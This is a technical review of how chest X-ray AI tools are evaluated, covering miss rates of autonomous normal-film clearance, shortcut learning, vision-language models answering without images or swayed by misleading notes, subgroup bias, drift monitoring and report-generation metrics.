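The tool had a sensitivity of 99.1% and cleared 28% of the normal films. Of the 130 films it cleared, 10 were abnormal (7.7%, interval 4% to 14%). This share is much higher than the tool's miss rate because 72% of the patients had an abnormal film. With so many abnormal films, a miss rate under 1% still produced ten misses, while the tool cleared only 120 normal films.

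Only one of the ten misses was critical, in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. His pneumonia was barely visible on the X-ray and showed up on CT five hours later. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), the radiologist had also reported the film as normal, so keeping a human reader would not have helped him. One critical miss among 130 cleared films is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 24.

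The radiologists' original reports identified 72% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because it did not clear 309 of the 429 normal films, and any reader who called that many normal films abnormal would miss few abnormal ones. The radiologists may also have left out minor findings on purpose.

### When the misses are worse

In 2024, Plesner, Müller and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. They set an AI tool to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%. Of the 1,961 patients, 1,231 had films with noteworthy findings, and the AI and the reports each missed 158 of these films. One chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the AI or the reports.

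| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The AI made almost twice as many critical misses, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.01). The other two differences could easily be due to chance. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner attributes the extra critical misses to the AI not considering the patient's situation, as radiologists do when they read a film. He concludes that an AI that clears films on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the standard of care.

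In this study, the AI needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to make as few critical misses as the radiologists. At that setting it would miss about 57 films in total, compared with the radiologists' 158. The 95.4% figure is uncertain because it rests on about 14 critical misses and one person's grading, and because the researchers derived it from the same films they used to compare the readers.

Plesner and colleagues also measured how many films the AI could clear at higher sensitivities. The numbers of abnormal films in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

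| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Abnormal share of cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 | about 25 | 6% |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99% to 98% clears only 41 more unremarkable films and about 13 more abnormal ones. One of the abnormal films came from a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist had reported it and referred her for CT. The AI missed it at the 98% setting but not at the two stricter ones.

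At the 99.9% sensitivity setting, the AI missed one of 1,231 abnormal films, but the researchers chose the threshold on those same films. The true sensitivity in similar patients could be as low as 99.5%, which would mean about six misses in the same number of films.

### Two UK studies and their denominators

Larger studies give a better idea of how often serious misses occur. One UK review compared ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports, which a language-processing tool had sorted into normal and abnormal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 films. In 426 cases, it called a film normal when the clinician had reported an abnormality, though the published summary doesn't make clear whether these overlap with the 9,821. Fifteen of the 426 cases were clinically significant, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

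*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which the software reads live cases but clinicians don't see its output. Annalise CXR Enterprise read 63,083 films over 12 months at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. It called 12,422 of the films normal, and expert reviewers identified 31 clinically significant misses.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 of all 63,083 films. The software cleared only 12,422 of them, so the misses were 0.25% of cleared films, or one in 400. The UK ChestLink review also uses cleared films as the denominator, and its rate of 0.15% is lower than Storey's comparable figure of 0.25%.

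| Study | All films | Cleared films | Serious misses | Share of all films | Share of cleared films (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | 1,529 | 130 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.8% (0.1–4.2%) |
| ChestLink review, UK | 82,761 | 9,821 | 15 | 0.02% | 0.15% (0.09–0.25%) |
| Storey and colleagues | 63,083 | 12,422 | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% (0.18–0.35%) |

The share of all films is useful for planning. A hospital group of this size can use it to predict about 31 serious misses a year, or one every 12 days. But the share also falls whenever the software clears fewer films, and it would be zero if the software cleared none. The last column is the relevant one for a patient whose film the software has cleared. The three studies may have defined a serious miss differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

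Storey and colleagues suggest using the software to move apparently normal films down the queue. A radiologist would still read them, so the 31 misses would become delays. If the software issued the final report, as ChestLink can where the law allows, those findings could go unnoticed until the patients became sicker.

### The films nobody checked again

The experts in Storey's trial reviewed only discordant cases, a form of partial verification. About 11,700 films (18.5%) were normal according to both the software and the reports. The remaining 750 or so films that the software classified as normal had reports labelled abnormal. Storey and colleagues excluded 412 cases because the program that labelled the reports had mislabelled them. If all 412 were among those 750, over half of the software's apparent misses were labelling errors, and the 31 serious misses came from the other 340 or so.

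The same program could also have labelled an abnormal report as normal. If the software called that film normal too, the case would have counted as agreement and no expert would have looked at it.

The 11,700 agreed films may also include findings that both the software and the radiologist missed. If one in 400 had a serious one, that would add 29 patients and raise the total from 31 to 60. These extra patients matter for judging how far to trust a cleared film, but the 31 are more relevant to deciding whether to remove the radiologist, who missed the extra findings too.

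If new readers reread 3,000 randomly chosen agreed films and found no serious miss, the shared miss rate would be below about 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, unless those readers had overlooked the same findings.

### Why results vary so much between populations

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that identifies normal chest X-rays. The last column of this table, calculated from the review's counts for five of those studies, shows that the result depends strongly on which patients are X-rayed.

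| Patients | Films | Abnormal | Sensitivity | Abnormal share of cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, UK | 3,229 | 83% | 94.5% | 27% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| Health check-ups, South Korea | 5,887 | 11% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.10% |

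The software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal films, yet only one in 1,000 of the films it cleared was abnormal. Almost everyone in that study had a normal film, so even inaccurate software would usually be right when it cleared one. The Danish software was far more sensitive, but a much larger share of the films it cleared were abnormal. A hospital that considers only one of these two measures could pick the wrong product.

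The studies also differ in what they count as normal. Plesner and colleagues counted only films with no abnormalities as normal in 2023, but accepted certain minor findings in 2024. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, a study of US outpatients, uses the category "no actionable disease", which includes films with well-defined findings that need no action. With a wider definition, the software can clear more films, and some results that would otherwise be misses count as correct.

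Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias. They put particular weight on a Moscow study that Vasilev also led. Their table lists 290 misses among 315,491 cleared films in that study, or 0.09%, and no false alarms. It would be extraordinary for software to clear all 315,201 normal films, so the calculation more likely counted every uncleared film as abnormal.

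### Checking after the software is in use

Nash and colleagues suggest rereading a random sample of cleared films, but a small sample would reveal only large problems. A 5% sample of a year's cleared films at the five NHS sites would be about 620 films. If the true rate were one serious miss in 400 films, the sample would have a 21% chance of containing none. If a software update doubled that rate, the expected number of serious misses in the sample would rise from about 1.6 to 3.1, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

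*Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) calculates that measuring a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point requires 1,741 cases. Measuring a rate of 0.25% with the same relative precision requires roughly four times as many cases, which is more than half of the films the software cleared at the five sites in a year. Hospitals can supplement the sample by looking for cleared patients who later have a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis.

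## Shortcuts, and performance in new hospitals and patient groups

AI systems often become less accurate when they move to another hospital, where the machines, patients and reporting habits differ. A confidence interval from the original test doesn't account for this, because it reflects only the chance involved in selecting the test patients. One reason for the drop is that a neural network learns whatever best predicts the labels in its training data, which may be a cue other than the disease itself. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A system that uses one stays accurate only while the cue and the disease occur together.

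### Hospital markings, chest drains and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In the labels, 34% of the Mount Sinai films and 1% of the NIH films had pneumonia. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai, 0.733 on those from the NIH and 0.815 on films from Indiana. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using the images, would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined films.

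The network could easily have done something similar. The researchers trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of films from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right differed between hospitals, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the total the same. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 on new films from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641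 is too large to be due to chance.

Signs of treatment can also be a shortcut. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on the film. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and found an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the software, because doctors may not have noticed their pneumothorax yet. But 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

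COVID-19 research produced some extreme examples of shortcuts, because many researchers took their positive and negative films from different sources. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published papers used negative films from a collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5, so a network could score well by telling adults from children.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical COVID-19 detection system using positive films from scientific papers and websites and negative films from the NIH. The system lost half its predictive performance on films from Spain. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film, the system's predictions shifted to match the markers. A system trained on films from a single Spanish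 region also performed badly on films from elsewhere, although the researchers had expected that dataset to be less prone to shortcuts.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the networks still relied on the source of the data even after the researchers had dealt with age differences and cropped the images to the lungs. The remaining cues may have included posture, since sicker patients are X-rayed lying down, or an X-ray machine that a hospital used only on its COVID-19 ward.

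External validation means testing a system on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It can expose reliance on one hospital's markers, but it may miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors use chest drains in every hospital, so a system that detects drains instead of disease may pass every external test. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can also recognise a patient's sex on films from any hospital. A lower external score doesn't prove that a system uses a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose or the new labels less accurate.

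### What the patient's earlier notes already predict

A chest X-ray can show signs of a patient's medical history, such as a pacemaker or an old scar, and a network may use these to predict what is wrong now. The doctor usually knows the history already, so the network is most useful if it can distinguish which of two patients with the same history has a new problem.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, tested this with MIMIC-CXR patients who had been in hospital before. They first trained a program to predict an X-ray's labels using only the discharge summaries from earlier admissions. Its AUC was 0.75 for oedema, 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.59 for pneumonia. They then paired each positive X-ray with a negative one from a patient with almost the same predicted risk, and ran an ordinary image classifier on the pairs.

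The classifier's AUC fell for all 13 labels. For pleural effusion it fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and for pneumothorax from 0.879 to 0.722, which is about the AUC of predictions made from the notes alone.

The classifier may have been using the patient's history, but the matched films may also have been harder to classify. Matching kept nearly all the positive films but replaced typical negative films with ones from high-risk patients, whose lungs may look abnormal for other reasons. Wang and colleagues can't rule this out. When they instead kept all the films and gave more weight to those whose labels were unexpected given the notes, the AUC fell less, and the drop was statistically significant for only six labels.

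Label errors could also explain part of the drop. The labels came from the CheXpert labeller, which, in Rafferty and Rajan's audit, marked a pneumothorax as present in many cases where the radiologists saw none. Reports probably mention a pneumothorax, if only to rule it out, more often in patients who have had one before. Whatever the cause, an AUC of 0.879 overstates how well the classifier separates patients whom a doctor would consider equally likely to have a pneumothorax.

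### Answering questions without the image

Vision-language models can also use the wording of a question as a shortcut. The question "Where is the pneumothorax?" implies that there is one, and some wrong answers in a multiple-choice test may be easy to rule out.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. They used the public training questions from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while some leading models have hundreds of billions. On the held-out test, the text-only model beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

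The text-only model had trained on up to 573,000 questions of the same type and learned which answers tended to be right, an advantage the radiologists presumably didn't have. The result shows that a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

General models that hadn't trained for a particular test also did well without images. When Asadi and colleagues left the images out of six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses inflate that figure. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But on a set of microscopy questions with five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 44% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

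The researchers also asked models about images they had not attached. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. If an upload failed in a hospital, such a model might produce a plausible report on an X-ray it never received.

A model that can answer without an X-ray may still use the image when given one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

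### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

A June 2026 audit tested whether models use the X-ray by swapping in another patient's X-ray and keeping the question the same. If the original shows an effusion and the new one doesn't, the answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?" should change from yes to no.

The audit tested eight systems with downloadable weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR: five vision-language models, two text-only models and one image classifier. One vision-language model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever film it received. Another, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed some answers, but not in line with the labels. The other three vision-language models and the image classifier did use the film, but when it was swapped for one with the opposite label, they repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

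Much of this was not visible in overall accuracy. One of the text-only models scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the vision-language models. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%.

The next table covers only questions whose answer depends on the film. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

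| System | What it receives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image only | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 57.4% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 53.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 50.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 43.3% |

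The best vision-language model scored 10.4 percentage points higher than the better text-only model. A separate test used 200 films, half with the finding and half without. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on it, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The audit didn't include the strongest commercial models, so it can't show how much those models depend on the film.

Neither Mirage nor the audit gives much reason to doubt image-only classifiers, which don't receive the question and so can't exploit its wording. RAD-DINO, the only such classifier in the audit, had the highest balanced accuracy, although it answered only 1,400 of the 1,976 questions in this comparison.

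But a classifier can still use drains and hospital markers without the swap test detecting it. The auditors matched the replacement films only on the finding in question. A replacement film with a pneumothorax would often also show a drain, so a classifier that relied on drains would still change its answer when it should.

The auditors also covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. RAD-DINO changed only 6% of its correct answers, and the three vision-language models that used the image changed 17.5% to 33.5%. Two radiologists also kept most of their correct answers in a similar test on 100 films, where one changed 38% and the other 13%. The auditors had asked them to judge from the rest of the image, and the marked box often didn't cover the whole finding. The systems' results therefore don't prove that they relied on the wrong part of the image.

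### Misleading notes

In a hospital, a vision-language model may receive the reason for the examination, an earlier report or a draft note along with the X-ray. Any of this text can be out of date or belong to another patient.

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested how such material affects ten models, using 240 films from MIMIC-CXR. For each film, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The models picked one of 12 labels, first from the film alone and then with extra material that was either reliable or misleading. The researchers counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer in cases it had got right from the film alone. The table gives averages for the ten models.

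| Extra material | Switched, reliable version | Switched, misleading version | Share of misleading switches that went to the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier film | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The models often switched answers even when the material was reliable, so only the difference between the reliable and misleading versions can be attributed to the misleading content. That difference was less than seven percentage points for the earlier film and 65 points for the draft note, and most of the switches with the draft note were to the finding it suggested. A vision-language model that is given a wrong draft may therefore repeat the error instead of catching it.

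Reliable notes can instead inflate a model's score. Average accuracy reached 66% when the models received a correct draft note, because the note mostly contained the answer. A test that supplies good notes may therefore measure how well a model reads text rather than X-rays.

The exact rates are uncertain because the models did poorly at the basic task. From the film alone, they chose the right label in 8.3% to 35.8% of cases, where random guessing would get 8.3%. Some correct answers were lucky guesses that almost any change to the prompt could reverse. GPT-5.5 got 73 films right, and about 15 of those would be luck if it guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the finding. The models also couldn't answer "unsure", and in a pilot test GPT-5.5 switched less often when the prompt dealt with conflicts between the text and the film. Still, in all ten models, misleading text was more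 likely than misleading images to shift answers towards the suggested finding.

A model can also reach the right answer by the wrong steps. *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checked the steps as well as the answer. To judge whether a heart was enlarged, a model had to choose a valid criterion, find the heart and the chest on the film, and compare their widths. Even the strongest of the ten models tested struggled.

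### Why a fixed threshold gives different error rates

A system that uses no shortcuts can still perform differently in another hospital. X-ray machines and their software produce images with different contrast and sharpness, which can raise or lower all of a system's scores. The patients may have milder disease, or more diseases at once. Prevalence also differs, which changes the predictive values.

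In an invented example, a system scores films for pleural effusion from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 42.5. At the hospital that developed it, films without an effusion score 30 on average and films with one score 55. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Hospital | Average score without effusion | Average score with effusion | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
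|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 55 | 89% | 89% | 0.96 |
| Equipment raises all scores by 5 | 35 | 60 | 96% | 77% | 0.96 |
| Equipment lowers all scores by 5 | 25 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Effusions are smaller | 30 | 45 | 60% | 89% | 0.86 |

In the second and third hospitals, the system ranks patients as well as before, so moving the threshold by 5 restores the original performance. An external validation that reported only the AUC would not reveal the problem. The task is harder in the fourth hospital, where lowering the threshold to 32.5 would bring sensitivity back to 89% but reduce specificity to 60%.

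The same thing can happen within one hospital. When Wang and colleagues used a single threshold for all their patients, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower in those whose notes suggested a high risk, because the classifier gave them higher scores overall. In low-risk patients, the single threshold missed more cases than necessary.

The way radiologists write reports can change a system's measured accuracy even when its output stays the same. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, while the NIH labels were stricter. This accounts for some of the difference in pneumonia rates, which were 34% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to go to the radiology department, so many more of them probably did have pneumonia.

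### Four commercial tools on 2,040 Danish patients

Testing several products on the same consecutive patients shows how they perform on an ordinary mix of cases. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four tools this way on 2,040 adults with a median age of 72. A third of the patients had at least one of three findings: pneumothorax, pleural effusion or airspace disease, which includes pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. The X-rays came from four hospitals in 2020, and the study compared the tools with 72 radiologists, according to HospiMedica's *Radiologists Beat AI in Detecting Common Lung Diseases on Chest X-Rays*.

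The ranges in the table run from the lowest of the four tools to the highest.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity, films with no more than one finding | Specificity, films with four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 0.83–0.88 | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.89–0.97 | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.94–0.97 | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

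The tools were much less reliable on complicated films. At a specificity of 27%, a tool wrongly reports airspace disease on 73% of the films that don't show it. A hospital would not learn this from a test that used mostly healthy people and patients with a single disease. According to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, all four tools misclassified scarring in both lungs of a 71-year-old man as airspace disease, while the radiologist's report was correct.

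Sensitivity was also generally lower for small or vague findings than for larger ones. It ranged from 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and effusions, depending on the tool and the finding, from 33% to 61% for vague airspace disease, and from 81% to 100% for larger findings.

The four tools had almost the same AUC for effusion, but their sensitivity ranged from 62% to 95%. They therefore seem to rank patients about equally well and to differ mainly in their thresholds. A hospital might detect many more effusions with the least sensitive tool by lowering its threshold, but it would also get more false alarms.

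The radiologists raised fewer false alarms. When they reported a pneumothorax, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 56% to 86% for the tools, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI*. The comparison shows what a hospital would have lost by replacing the radiologists' routine reports with these tools, but not who is better at reading a film on its own, because the radiologists could also draw on the patient's history and earlier films. In a press release from RSNA (2023), Plesner said that AI is effective at identifying normal films but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses". The tools may have improved since then.

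### An adult tool on children

Children are an extreme case of a new patient group, because few products are designed for them. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 958 children aged 2 to 14. The product has European clearance for patients aged 14 and over. One author worked for Lunit.

At the adult threshold of 15 out of 100, the tool detected 175 of the 200 children with a relevant finding (87.5%) and had a specificity of 82.3%. Sensitivity was similar at ages 2 to 6 (88%) and 7 to 14 (86%), but specificity was 74% in the younger group and 90% in the older one. Young children have a large thymus, a gland in front of the heart, and the researchers suspect that the tool sometimes flagged its shadow as an enlarged heart.

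They then looked for a better threshold and arrived at 44.5.

| | Threshold 15 | Threshold 44.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a finding whom the tool missed | 25 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Children without a finding for whom it raised an alarm | 134 of 758 | about 58 of 758 |

The new threshold of 44.5 avoids 76 false alarms but misses 15 more children, so the researchers' claim that it supports safer use in children is debatable. Their method gave equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, but a doctor worried about missed pneumonia might prefer the old threshold. They also chose the new threshold using the same films they tested it on, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

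Results also varied by finding, which the average does not show. At the adult threshold, the tool detected 85% of consolidations but only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis and 18 of 27 effusions. It found both pneumothoraces, but two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often it would miss one.

### Underdiagnosis and biased labels

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that networks trained on public chest X-ray datasets underdiagnosed some groups more than others, meaning they more often classified sick patients in those groups as healthy. The groups were women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes.

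Shortcuts are one possible cause of performance gaps between patient groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. Chest drains were more common in one sex than the other, and the networks used drains to recognise a pneumothorax. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that saw only the gap might have attributed it to differences in anatomy.

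Differences in case mix can also cause accuracy gaps between patient groups. If one group has more small effusions and the other more large ones, the system will miss more effusions in the first group even if it treats identical films identically. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels. In the image-swapping audit, the largest accuracy gap between men and women, 5.9 percentage points, was for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a text-only model that received no films. That gap must have come from the questions and labels, or from chance.

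Balancing the labels doesn't help if they are less accurate in one group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with an effusion. In one scenario, the system is worse in group B, where it misses 30 effusions, but the radiologists' reports leave out 25 of those, so most of its misses aren't counted. This could happen if more of group B were in intensive care, where doctors may not bother to report a minor effusion. In another scenario, the system is equally good in both groups, but the labelling software wrongly adds 30 effusions in group B because the reports there more often mention effusions to rule them out. The system can then appear to miss more effusions in group B.

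| | Group A | Group B, gap hidden | Group B, false gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effusions the system detects | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Positive labels | 100 | 75 | 130 |
| Positive labels the system agrees with | 90 | 70 | 93 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 93% | 72% |

The hidden gap is more dangerous because the system appears to perform slightly better in the group where it misses three times as many effusions. To find such a gap, testers need CT scans, later diagnoses or careful new readings for a sample of patients in each group.

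Comparisons between patient groups also need enough positive films. With 50 per group, a measured difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. Studies that split their patients by sex, age and ethnicity at once soon have too few positive films in each group.

### Removing the image and cleaning the questions

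Testing a vision-language model without the image takes little effort, and the result should be reported with any benchmark score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without telling it. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can score from the text alone.

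Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning up existing benchmarks. It removes every question that at least one of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. They tried it with three models on three benchmarks, none specific to chest X-rays, and 23–26% of the questions remained. The ranking of the models changed on two of the benchmarks.

B-Clean probably removes too many questions. If three models guess independently on questions with five options, at least one will be right by luck on 49% of them. The method also keeps the questions that the models guess wrong. On the cleaned set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

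To check whether an image classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, a tester can separately score the cases where the shortcut is absent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for pneumothoraces without drains. They found the problem by having a radiologist review the network's errors, many of which were pneumothoraces without a drain. They also tried software that groups films by how the network represents them. It separated most of the films with drains from those without, but it did much less well on a set of bone X-rays, so it can't replace the radiologist's review.

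### Local validation and monitoring

Before using a system, a hospital can run it on its own recent films and compare the results with good labels. Consecutive patients are best, because they include the complicated films on which the Danish tools did badly. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 140 films with the finding, which means about 1,400 consecutive films if one patient in ten has it. It should also check the results separately for portable films, small findings and the main patient groups, although these groups will often be too small for firm conclusions.

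If the system ranks patients well but makes too many errors of one kind, the hospital can move the threshold, as tuberculosis programmes do, and check the new threshold on a separate set of films. Separate thresholds for each patient group may work better than a single one, but only if the labels are equally good across groups. In the example with the hidden gap, a hospital relying on the labels would see no reason to lower the threshold for group B, where the system misses the most cases.

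A system that passes can get worse later, which is called drift, when the hospital buys new machines, the patients change or the developer updates the software. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified which of the two departments every test film came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a pneumonia detector could use the make of the machine as a cue. If the hospital then bought different machines or moved the existing ones, that cue would lead to errors.

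The simplest way to monitor the system is to track the share of films it flags. In the invented effusion example, if 10% of patients have an effusion, the system flags 18% of films at the original hospital. If new equipment raised all the scores by 5, the share would jump to 30%, and someone would notice within days. But if the effusions became smaller and sensitivity fell from 89% to 60%, the share would only drop to 15%. A fall in prevalence from 10% to about 6% would have about the same effect, so the hospital might conclude that fewer of its patients had effusions.

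More elaborate software compares new films with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that this kind of software catches obvious outliers but can miss subtle changes in how the images are taken, even when those changes make the system less accurate. Automatic alarms therefore can't replace checking a sample of films against better labels. The best time to check an extra sample is right after a new machine is installed or software is updated.

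## Testing AI-written reports

A tester can check a yes-or-no answer against a single label, but a drafted report makes many statements. Suppose a film shows a small pneumothorax on the right and a nodule in the left lung. A draft could leave out the nodule, report an effusion that isn't there, put the pneumothorax on the left or call it large. One draft can contain several of these errors, and some matter far more to the patient than others.

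Good reports also differ in length and wording. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* compared five vision-language models with radiologists in the emergency department of a Korean hospital. The median length was 5 words for the radiologists' reports and 275 for those from one of the models, Google's MedGemma. A useful score must reflect only the differences that affect care.

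### Automatic scores on one pair of sentences

Most automatic scores compare the draft with the reference report, which is the report a radiologist wrote for the same film. Suppose the reference report reads "No right pneumothorax is seen" and the draft reads "Right pneumothorax is seen".

The oldest scores measure word overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. All four words of the draft are in the reference, which has five, so the draft scores 0.89 out of 1. BLEU measures how many of the draft's single words, pairs, triples and groups of four also occur in the reference. All of them do, but BLEU penalizes the draft for being one word shorter, so it scores 0.78. A draft that read "The right lung is fully expanded" would be consistent with the radiologist's report, but it would score 0.36 on ROUGE-L and 0 on BLEU. BERTScore compares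 a language network's representations of the words' meanings, so it handles synonyms better. But two sentences that share nearly all their words will usually still be rated as similar.

Other scores extract the findings from both texts and compare those. The CheXbert labeller should mark pneumothorax as absent in the reference and present in the draft, which gives an F1 of 0. However, its 14 categories don't record where a finding is, so a draft that put a real pneumothorax on the wrong side would still get full marks. RadGraph also extracts body parts and how they relate to the findings. It can detect a wrong side, but its simplest version might give our draft half marks because "right" matches.

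The newest scores use a language model to evaluate the draft. GREEN uses a fairly small model to list the draft's errors and sort them by type. RadFact checks whether each sentence in the draft follows from the reference. CRIMSON uses GPT-5.2 to find errors and weight them by severity. A competent language model should detect that our draft has invented a pneumothorax. These scores cost more to run, though, and CRIMSON's results vary enough that its developers averaged five runs.

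### How well the scores match radiologists' error counts

Researchers test a score by comparing it with the number of errors radiologists count in the same reports. In the usual test set, ReXVal, six radiologists counted the errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 films. The candidates are real reports on other patients, chosen because they resemble the reference report.

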